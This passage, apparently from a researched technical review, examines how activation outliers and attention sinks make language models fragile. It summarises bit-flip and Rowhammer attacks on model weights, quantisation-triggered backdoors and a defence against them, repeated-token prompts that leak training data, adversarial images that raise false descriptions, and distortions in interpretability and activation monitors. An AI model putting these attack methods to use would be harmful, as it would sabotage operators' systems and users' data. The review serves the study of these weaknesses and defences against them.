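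It is also unclear which kind of outlier the amplifier is. Liu and Chen recorded only the largest value of each dimension over all tokens, so their data don't distinguish a dimension that is large for one token from one that is large for thousands. At least in Llama-2-7B, the amplifier is not a massive activation, because those occur in two other dimensions. The amplifiers in Llama-2-7B and OPT-125M both peak above 6.0, so either could be an outlier feature if it is that large for enough tokens and in enough layers.

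The value of 141 in Qwen2.5-7B is harder to classify. It exceeds the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations, but it was measured in the normalised hidden state, where entries in this model cannot exceed 60 before they are multiplied by learned gains. A gain must therefore have more than doubled this entry, and the value in the residual stream may be quite different. Counting the tokens with large values would settle the classification for all three models.

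Liu and Chen found the best evidence that outliers cause these failures by repeating the random trials on rotated copies of the four models in the first table. Rotation spreads each large value over many dimensions, and none of the rotated copies failed. The copies received the same rate of flips and computed practically the same function as the originals, so the flips probably caused failures in the originals because large values were concentrated in single dimensions.

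In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) used activation outliers to help choose which weights to corrupt, and 4-bit models collapsed after 1 to 24 bit flips. In Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity from 13.8 to 665 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 39.5% to 23.5%, slightly below guessing. Mistral-7B needed 24 flips, and its perplexity rose only to 139. Outliers are therefore a useful guide to critical weights, but these results don't show that most weights next to an outlier are critical.

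### Evidence for other causes

Guo and colleagues tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They allowed only bit flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, which rules out values like the 32,768 above. With 16-bit weights, one flip was enough to reduce every model's MMLU accuracy to zero, from original scores between 53% and 77%.

An accuracy of zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had stopped giving answers in the required form, but they had not necessarily lost all their knowledge. Flips chosen using MMLU lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 79% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83% to 41% for Qwen3-8B, which is still above chance for both models.

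In each model, Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 critical bits, and flipping any one of them could push MMLU accuracy below guessing. These bits formed clear clusters but were spread across several layers and parameter types. When the researchers excluded the component of Llama-3.1-8B with the most critical bits, they still found 18 elsewhere. Each model therefore has several single points of failure, and protecting only the most obvious one would leave it vulnerable to the others.

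Outliers could still be the cause despite this spread. An outlier dimension can run through most of the network, and in every layer it is multiplied by a normalisation gain and by a row of weights in each matrix that takes it as input. If errors in those weights are the most damaging, we would expect critical bits in many layers and many types of parameter. Guo and colleagues did not measure the activations that their critical weights multiply, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not support it.

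Guo and colleagues cut Gemma-3-12B's MMLU accuracy from 72% to zero by flipping one bit, even though Owen and colleagues found that zeroing this model's massive activations had almost no effect. It is unclear whether the outliers amplify the error even though the model doesn't need them, or whether the failure has nothing to do with outliers. When Guo and colleagues could change only the 8-bit weights, they found no single fatal bit and needed five flips to bring accuracy down to 4%. The single fatal bits were therefore in parameters that their 8-bit version keeps in floating point, such as normalisation gains.

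In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (November 2026), Wang, Larson and colleagues compared five methods of choosing which bits to flip, including the one from *Invisible Hands*. They flipped 64 bits from each method, one at a time. The table shows how many flips raised perplexity to 100 or more. Some bits may have been chosen by more than one method.

| Model | Intact perplexity | Bits chosen with the help of outliers | Bits from the most damaging method | All five methods |
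|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.43 | 2 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 76 of 320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.58 | 0 of 64 | 4 of 64 | 4 of 320 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.95 | 1 of 64 | 62 of 64 | 108 of 320 |

Most weights that look important because of outliers are therefore harmless when only one of them changes. The comparison slightly disadvantages the outlier method, which was designed for flipping several bits together. It also doesn't show whether the damaging bits found by the other methods are also in weights that multiply outlier activations.

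Gemma-2-2B is much less vulnerable than the other two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in activation outliers partly explain this, but they did not test the hypothesis. Ablations by Owen and colleagues loosely fit this explanation. Of these three models, zeroing massive activations did the least damage in Gemma-2-2B and the most in a later version of Mistral-7B, the same order as in the last column, but with only three models that could easily be chance. Gemma-2-2B is also the smallest of the three and normalises the output of each block, and either difference might matter more than the outliers.

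Together, these results are good evidence that outliers cause some one-bit failures, mainly in 8-bit models. The share of failures they cause is unknown. Measuring the inputs to all the critical weights in a few models would be a fairly simple way to find out.

### Useless output and endless generation

An attacker can deny users a working model either by making it produce useless output or by making it continue producing output long after it should have stopped, which wastes computing time and money.

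Most of the failures above leave the model useless. Wang and colleagues found that a damaged model often gives the same output whatever the question. With 53 of the 64 bits from the most damaging method, Llama-2-7B chose the same next token for more than half of the MMLU questions, often a newline or a blank. An operator would notice this at once from a few answers. Other flips are harder to notice. At least 14 bits from another method made the model choose one token for more than half of the questions while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth, so an accuracy test alone could miss them.

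A language model stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of its answer. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (August 2026), Lin, Zheng and colleagues found that a few experts in mixture-of-experts models are unusually active when the model is about to stop. If the router no longer chooses those experts, the model may keep writing until it reaches its length limit.

The paper's most striking figure is an average increase in output length of 5,912%, but the researchers obtained it by switching experts off directly, not by flipping bits. The effects of their simulated bit flips varied widely. Flips against two experts lengthened Mixtral-8x7B's outputs by between 1% and 202%, depending on the task, and flips against 25 experts lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's outputs by between 177% and 556%. Some of the percentages for other models are far higher, partly because the normal answer to a classification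 question is short. An answer that grows from one token to the experiment's limit of 1,024 counts as an increase of more than 100,000%.

A model can stay accurate while its answers get longer. Mixtral still classified 84% of news articles correctly after the flips against two experts, the same as before. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, flips against six experts made answers longer but also lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 2%.

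This mechanism doesn't require an outlier, because the flips act on the router's choice of expert. GPT-OSS, for example, has no massive activations, although it does have outlier dimensions. The mechanism also isn't a single point of failure in the strict sense, because the attack used three flips per expert, for a total of six in Mixtral and 75 in GPT-OSS. A limit on output length caps the cost of each request but leaves the corrupted router in place.

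### Flipping bits in real memory

In all these experiments on language models, the researchers changed the stored numbers in software. An outside attacker would have to change them in the memory of a running machine. The main way to do this without physical access is Rowhammer, in which a program reads rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits.

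*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first such attack on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. One flip reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attacker did not need administrator rights but had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and error correction had to be off. Nvidia confirmed the problem and advised customers to switch on error correction (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*).

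Error correction stores extra bits with the data. On these cards, it can repair one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. It can therefore repair an isolated flipped bit, the fault described in the studies of single points of failure. However, it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some users leave it off.

Lin, Qu and colleagues made the attack far stronger in *GPUThor* (2026). On four Nvidia workstation cards without error correction, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, roughly 100 to 500 times as many as the best earlier GPU attack had produced on an A6000. They also attacked the A6000 with error correction on. About once an hour, they caused an error that the card could detect but not repair, which stopped every program on it and forced a reset. They estimate that an attacker could keep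 such a card out of service for five and a half hours a day. In the four memory banks they attacked, they found only one error that went undetected.

The researchers also gained full control of the host computer with error correction switched on. Preparation took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that they informed Nvidia in April 2026 and that the company issued a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing power for research in the United States, passed Nvidia's guidance on to its security contacts a few days later.

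These results don't yet demonstrate an attack on a large language model. The physical attacks disrupted image classifiers, graphics cards and host computers. *GPUThor* also produced no bit flips on the newer cards tested or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. A model on a rented workstation card is therefore more exposed than one on a typical data-centre GPU, at least to this version of the attack.

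Even on a vulnerable card, the attacker can flip only certain bits. At the rate measured on the A6000 without error correction, about one bit in 75,000 can flip. If a model has 50 critical bits, the chance that at least one of them can be flipped is below one in a thousand. The attacker would also have to influence where the weights are stored in memory.

Finding the critical bits is the easier part, because so many weights are public. A company that fine-tunes an open model gains little protection by keeping its version secret. Wang and colleagues chose bits using only Llama-2-7B, then flipped the same bits in three models that combine it with an image encoder. Each of the 64 bits chosen by the most damaging method cut these models' accuracy by at least half.

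### Easier means of sabotage

Anyone who can write to a model's weights usually has simpler ways to do damage than flipping one well-chosen bit. An employee with access to the stored model could delete it or replace it with random numbers. An outsider who gains full control of the computer, as in the *GPUThor* attack, could stop the service. An outsider who can only hammer the memory could keep crashing the card without knowing anything about the model.

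This objection is convincing if the attacker wants to take the model out of service, because outliers then add little to what the attacker can already do, and operators have more reason to worry about the access itself. Outliers matter more to an attacker who can cause only a few bit flips on a card without error correction, where the choice of bit determines whether the model collapses or is unaffected.

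The objection is also weaker if the attacker wants the model to keep running. A flip in memory doesn't alter the copy on disk, so checking the stored file won't reveal it, and reloading the model erases the evidence. Operators might notice a crash much sooner than longer or slightly worse answers. But the studies that show these subtle effects simulated the flips, often several at once, and the router attack shows that such effects needn't involve outliers.

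### Outliers planted before release

A publisher can sabotage a model without unauthorised access to users' systems, because users install the model themselves. The publisher can plant outliers in the weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after a user quantises it. Someone who tests only the full-precision version would miss the problem.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park tested defences against this attack in November 2026. The bad behaviour never appeared at 16 bits but appeared in 68.2% of tests after quantisation. Three older defences left the rate between 58.7% and 69.4%, so one of them did not help. The paper's new method compares the quantised layers with the originals on harmless prompts and adds a correction for the largest differences. The compact version lowered the rate to 6.9% and the full version to 0.3%, without reducing accuracy on MMLU.

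The compact version adds about 3% to a quantised model's memory use. In tests against other attacks that quantisation triggers, the full version raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which offsets some of the memory saved by quantising. Seo and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and try to keep the differences small on harmless prompts.

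## Failures caused through the input

Someone without access to a model's weights can still choose its input, and the input determines which tokens become attention sinks. The usual sink can be missing, or sinks can form at tokens that do not normally become sinks. Both failures can happen without an attacker, and the best-documented one is a side effect of saving memory.

### Losing the first tokens

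A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This store grows with the conversation, and a simple way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the store, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

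The content of the first four tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when researchers replaced them with line breaks. Performance collapses as soon as the text outgrows the cache, even if only the first token is missing.

The failure occurs because each head's attention weights must sum to one. Once the sink's key is gone, a head that gave it 90% of its weight redistributes that share to the other tokens, and each gets ten times as much as before. A head that was nearly inactive becomes fully active, and this happens in many heads at once.

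The oldest token still in the cache can't take over as the sink. Its key was computed when other tokens preceded it, so it never developed massive activations. This is presumably why recomputing the whole window for every new token also works, since it makes the oldest token a true first token. Keeping the original first tokens is up to 22 times faster than recomputing, and perplexity stayed stable on texts of four million tokens. The model still can't use anything it has discarded.

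Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on other models. The table lists perplexities, and the store had the same total size in every row.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia get noticeably worse without their first tokens, but they don't collapse. Falcon-7B also lost less performance than Llama-2-7B when Owen and colleagues zeroed the models' massive activations.

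Llama-2-7B needs to keep several of its first tokens, perhaps because its training texts did not all begin with the same one. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models. When every training text began with a special learned token, keeping only that token gave a perplexity of 18.01, while a standard model needed its first two tokens to reach 18.05. But the special token also became a single point of failure. Without it, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model without its first tokens.

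A third model used a modified softmax that lets a head's weights add up to less than one. This should have reduced its need for an attention sink, but its perplexity without the first tokens was 29,214. These figures come from one small model of each kind and a single book, so they are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual remedy is now to always keep the first token. This failure is therefore mainly a risk for engineers who write their own memory-saving code.

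### A missing start-of-text marker

Software normally puts the start-of-text marker in front of every prompt, but a configuration mistake can leave it out. Owen and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText with and without the marker.

| Model | With marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
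| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 |

The first three models have massive activations only when the marker is present. Losing those activations may explain the failure of Gemma-7B, which also collapsed when Owen and colleagues left the marker in place and zeroed the activations. It is a less likely explanation for Gemma-2-9B, where zeroing them did little harm, although later layers may have rebuilt part of what zeroing removed. Gemma-3-12B also barely reacted to zeroing but did much worse without the marker. Perhaps these models never learned to process text that starts without one.

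In Mistral-7B-v0.3, a sink can move without harm. Without the marker, almost none of the model's heads have a sink at the first position, but perplexity stays the same. Zeroing the remaining massive activations still raises perplexity to 1.8 million, so another token must have become the sink.

A model's dependence on the marker seems to come from its training. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained with the marker always in first place lost its sink and much of its performance when they removed the marker. A model trained without the marker formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. Developers could probably avoid the dependence with little loss in performance, because Peng and colleagues found almost no difference in ability between models trained with and without the marker. On HellaSwag, for example, their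 longer-trained models scored 59.1% and 59.0%.

### Repeated tokens

Users can also create sinks where none belong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to other text, much of it nonsense. A small fraction of the outputs contained passages copied directly from the training data.

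Yona and colleagues traced this kind of failure in open models to the two stages that normally create the attention sink. The first attention layer marks the first token, and feed-forward units then respond to the mark. In Llama-2, the heads that add the mark tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has no other token to attend to.

A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same attention output as a first token. Suppose that a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and that no attention score exceeds another by more than $\Delta$. The last copy then gives the ordinary tokens a share of its attention of at most

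$$\frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta}+n}$$

The share falls towards zero as $n$ grows. In the first layer all the copies have the same value vector, because RoPE, the usual way of encoding position, changes only queries and keys. The last copy's attention output is therefore almost exactly its own value vector, as it is for a first token. Yona and colleagues prove that this similarity holds throughout the network as $n$ goes to infinity.

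The formula also suggests why the failure requires so many copies. With ten ordinary tokens, 1,000 copies and equal scores, the ordinary tokens get only 1% of the attention. If their scores are 5 higher, as one might expect in heads whose queries match other tokens, they still get 60%. In the experiments, false sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in an early Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some tokens in Llama-2 never produced them, and Yona and colleagues do not know why.

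In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) fed five open models 64 copies of one token with nothing before them. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position had massive activations. When the researchers inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations faded at the positions after it. This fits the formula, since 64 copies are too few to outweigh one other token if its score is high enough. The effect was also consistent in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B it was weaker and depended on the tokens chosen.

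Forcing the sixteenth token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself raised the share of heads with an attention sink there from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. The mechanism is therefore common across model families, but its strength varies.

Not every effect of repetition comes from false sinks. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a word before a new sentence and measured how likely the model was to use that word in it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability peaked at 22% with three copies and fell to 6.5% with 30. All 13 models showed some decline when Wang compared each word's peak probability with its probability at 30 copies. Two of the models read text in both directions, so their first token can attend to later ones and the explanation above can't apply to them. Wang does not attribute the effect to sinks.

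### Similar tokens and a correction

Yona and colleagues show that rejecting prompts that repeat one token hundreds of times would not be enough to protect Llama-2, because different heads in its first layer mark different groups of tokens. If a text contains only tokens from one group, the head for that group can mark them all as first tokens, even if no token repeats. The researchers confirmed that such texts produce unusually large hidden states, but they did not measure how often the model then diverges or reveals training data. They found this grouping only in Llama-2.

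Their correction acts on the second stage. While the model reads the prompt, the software records how strongly the unit that creates the sink responds to the second token. This response is normally an ordinary one, and the software reuses its value for every later token, so only the first token can trigger the unit. In their examples, the corrected model keeps repeating the word as asked. This is good evidence that the false sinks cause the divergence, but they don't report a success rate over many prompts.

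The table shows how the correction changed scores on five unrelated tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for Llama-2-7B, but Mistral-7B got slightly worse on all five tests. The correction also doesn't change the first layer, so the model still can't distinguish a long run of one repeated token from a first token.

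It is less clear how false sinks lead to leaks of training data, and Yona and colleagues say the mechanism remains unknown. Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, responded to one repeated word with a passage that resembles a website in that data. But the passage paraphrases a common explanation of 3D printing, so it is weak evidence of memorisation.

### False descriptions of images

Models that describe images can form sinks in the middle of their answers, often at a comma or an article. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Mirage in the Eyes* that the sentences after such a sink match the image less well and more often mention things that aren't in it. They altered images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to make models form more of these sinks.

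They tested four open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4 checked each sentence of the descriptions against human-written facts about the image. The table gives the percentage of sentences with false content. They applied the random noise and the attack at three strengths each, and the table shows the most harmful strength for each.

| Model | Original image | Random noise | Attack |
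|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.9 |

More than half of the sentences were already wrong without an attack, and the attack raised that share by five or six percentage points. In MiniGPT-4, random noise did nearly as much damage as the attack. The same was true of InstructBLIP when measured by words instead of sentences, with 70.2% of words false under noise and 70.8% under attack.

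Images prepared on LLaVA-1.5 and then shown to Shikra caused the largest increase among the open models without an added defence. They raised the share of false sentences by 10.9 points and the share of false words by 12.7. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target model. The share of false words also rose in the two commercial models, by 3.4 and 5.3 points.

An existing defence that discourages sinks did not stop the attack. With it, MiniGPT-4 made false statements in 44% of its sentences about the original images and 61% of those about the altered ones. The defence may handle only natural sinks well, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or the sinks may be only part of the cause, because the attack was designed to change the hidden states as well as the attention. Either way, the attack caused a moderate loss of accuracy in models that were already unreliable. This is much weaker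 evidence of a single point of failure than the collapse of Llama-2 without its first tokens.

### How long the harm lasts

All of these failures leave the weights intact, so the next conversation starts with a working sink. A software fault, by contrast, recurs in every conversation until someone fixes it.

A user who submits thousands of repeated tokens mostly disrupts their own conversation, which limits the appeal of the attack. The exception is when the model leaks training data, because the leak can't be undone. Altered images can also harm other people, for example if an attacker posts one online and someone else asks a model to describe it.

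Sinks can also contribute to lasting sabotage, but this requires access to training. Su and colleagues report that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, persist better when the trigger is at a sink position.

### Tests on newer models

There seems to be no published test from 2026 of whether repeated tokens make the leading models diverge, or whether the image attack works on them. The models in the image study are long out of date. Kiya and colleagues examined activations in older open models rather than the quality of their output.

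Fu and colleagues examined the internals of some newer open models. In Qwen3-4B, the first token of an ordinary sentence had a value vector of length 0.46, while the other tokens had value vectors of length 2.6 to 4.8. When the input was one word repeated, every token had a value vector of length 0.46, so each copy looked like a sink. GPT-OSS kept its usual sink pattern under repetition because its attention has learned sinks built in. This design is a promising defense against the repeated-token failure, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether it prevents the failure in the model's output.

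A different failure does affect recent models. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that trap a model in an endless loop, with tests on models including Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The model can't stop repeating itself, whereas in the repeated-token failure it stops when it should continue. With altered images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped every time, up to the 4,096-token limit. Weakening selected dimensions in one early layer ended all of these loops, but 60% of answers still looped under one of the text attacks. Zhang and colleagues trace the loops through the residual stream, not attention sinks, so their results don't show that the sink mechanism is still vulnerable in these models.

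## Interpreting and monitoring hidden states that contain outliers

Outliers can mislead researchers even when the model works correctly. Many methods for studying hidden states reduce thousands of numbers to one score, and if a few of those numbers are much larger than the rest, the score depends mostly on them. The same problem may affect the monitors that AI companies now run on their models' activations, but there is much less evidence for this.

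### Similarity between hidden states

Researchers often compare two hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose the ordinary parts of two hidden states each have length 10 and are at right angles, so the cosine similarity between them is 0. If both hidden states also have the value 50 in one outlier dimension, their dot product is 2,500, each has a squared length of 2,600, and their cosine similarity is 0.96. Even if the ordinary parts pointed in opposite directions, the cosine similarity of the full hidden states would still be 0.92.

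*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to this score in four models with 768 dimensions, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions contributed 97% of the average. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than about 3%.

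A large constant pushes all the similarity scores towards 1 but doesn't necessarily change which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top dimension and checked how well the new scores matched the old ones. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new scores explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a search for the most similar tokens in that layer would mostly have compared their values in one dimension.

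The same dimensions mattered much less to the models' predictions. Zeroing them in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the output. A dimension can dominate cosine similarity without being a single point of failure, so this measure is a poor way to find critical components.

The remedy that worked best was standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean $\mu_k$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

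$$z_k = \frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the example above, subtracting the mean removes the shared 50. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for dimensions that vary widely, which subtraction alone does not fix. After standardising, similarities between words agreed better with human ratings in every model, except in the early layers of BERT. Late layers now did about as well as the middle layers, so their apparent loss of much of the words' meaning had been an artefact of how similarity was measured.

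Standardising works less well for massive activations. If a dimension is close to zero at every token except one, the value at that token becomes about $\sqrt{n}$ in a text of $n$ tokens, however large it was. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a value of 2,622 becomes about 32, and the differences between ordinary tokens in that dimension shrink by a factor of about 83. Setting spike tokens aside before computing the mean and standard deviation probably works better.

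### Compression in the middle layers

Several studies had found that hidden states seem to collapse towards a few directions in the middle layers of a model. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that massive activations force this to happen. Their proof treats the hidden states of a text as the rows of a matrix. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction is then at least

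$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens align with the first. The proof only has to consider the first token's own direction. The first token contributes all of $M$ along it and the others contribute $\alpha R$, and the best possible direction can't do worse.

If the first token's hidden state has length 1,000, the others have length 10 and $\alpha$ is zero, the bound is 99% for a text of 100 tokens, 91% for 1,000 tokens and 50% for 10,000. The apparent compression therefore depends on the number of tokens in the text, even if no individual hidden state changes.

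The measurements agree with the theorem. In six models, the hidden states became concentrated in a few directions at the same layers where the first token's hidden state grew. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the feed-forward output that creates the massive activations in Llama-3-8B, but only at the first token. Their entropy measure, which is low when few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The attention sinks disappeared, although they survived in some other models.

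But the theorem describes the whole matrix, and one very long row is enough to satisfy it. It does not imply that the ordinary tokens lie close to a line, so "the middle layers compress the text" can be a misleading summary. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when the first token's row is left out. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction still accounts for 99.7% without that row, presumably because later tokens also have massive activations.

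Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps with tasks such as classification and retrieval. Performance on these tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through their models, where the compression occurs. This shows only that the two occur at the same depth. A better test would remove the massive activations and see whether the classifiers got worse. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) instead took its classifier inputs from layer 10 of Evo, a DNA model, just before massive activations and compression begin at layer 11, partly for numerical stability in bfloat16.

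Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report first-token spikes and sinks in GPT-OSS-20B, where Qiu, Huang and colleagues had found neither. The sinks appear in some layers and not others, perhaps because only every other layer lets all tokens attend to the first token. The conflicting reports make it less certain that GPT-OSS lacks massive activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary:

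$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction $d_j$ represents something a person can understand, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They call these directions features, but the word has a different meaning in "outlier features".

The usual score for an autoencoder is the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained share $U$ into a part along the dominant direction and a part for everything else:

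$$U = w_1 U_1 + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, which is about 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance even though it failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the readable content should be.

Outliers also distort the search for important features. An autoencoder can rebuild a signal of 100 along one direction with a single feature of strength 100, or with two features of strength 100, each tilted 60 degrees away from the signal on opposite sides. Each of the two contributes 50 along the signal, and their sideways parts, about 87 each, cancel. If a researcher deletes one, nothing cancels the other's sideways part, and the model's predictions get worse. The deleted feature then looks essential, even though another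 training run may use a completely different pair.

To see how common this is, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from different random starting points and took the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. The table shows how many of these had a close match in another run. The third column is for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and the last column is for a design that penalises their total strength.

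| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Matched, fixed number | Matched, strength penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

The penalty helps because the tilted pair has a total strength of 200, twice that of the single feature. Llama-3.1-8B does better than GPT-2 because its tilted features are active almost exclusively at the start-of-text marker, so deleting one does less damage.

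Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by deleting only the sideways part of each important feature. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature. Removing a dictionary feature can therefore appear to reveal a single point of failure in the model when the fragility is actually in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction also fell, by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

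Other projects handle large values more simply. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, leaves out start, end and padding tokens and divides all hidden states by one fixed number. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rescales every hidden state to the same length, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises each dimension.

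Leaving out the first token is reasonable if the aim is to find features for topics and grammar, but the autoencoder then never learns to represent the token that receives much of the attention. A researcher who wants to know why a head is inactive would follow its attention back to a hidden state that the dictionary doesn't cover. Inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction at that token could also damage the attention sink. Both problems follow from how the method works, but none of these projects measured them. Leaving out the first token also doesn't help much when spike tokens occur later in the text, as the Qwen result shows.

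The length of a hidden state can distort an autoencoder's features even without massive activations. An autoencoder normally measures a feature's strength with a dot product, which doubles if the hidden state doubles in length, although the next block normalises most of that difference away. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaces the dot product with cosine similarity multiplied by the length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 would give the standard method, but the learned power was about 0.26 in Qwen3-8B. On eight classification tasks, the best single feature was right 80.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for the standard method, and reconstruction was equally good. Standard features that had no match in the new dictionary were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of hidden states as on the shortest. However, the standard method was better at recognising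 sentiment, so length can carry useful information.

### Whether outliers carry information

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations are nearly constant and that their averages can replace them. For the start-of-text marker, this is partly because it cannot attend to later tokens, so its hidden state is the same for every prompt.

Qwen3-4B is a better test because it has no such marker, so its first token is an ordinary word that differs between texts. Shi and colleagues compared the hidden states of first tokens from several kinds of task and found that, once the massive activations had formed, these states had nearly the same length and direction regardless of the input.

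*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) argues that very large dimensions carry meaning. The researchers zeroed one dimension at a time in every layer of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on 57 MMLU subjects, with 50 questions each. Zeroing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, slightly below chance. Zeroing the tenth most damaging lowered it by 4.3 points, or about two questions per subject. This is good evidence that the model depends on a few dimensions, but not that they store knowledge of a subject, because zeroing a dimension removes its constant part along with any content.

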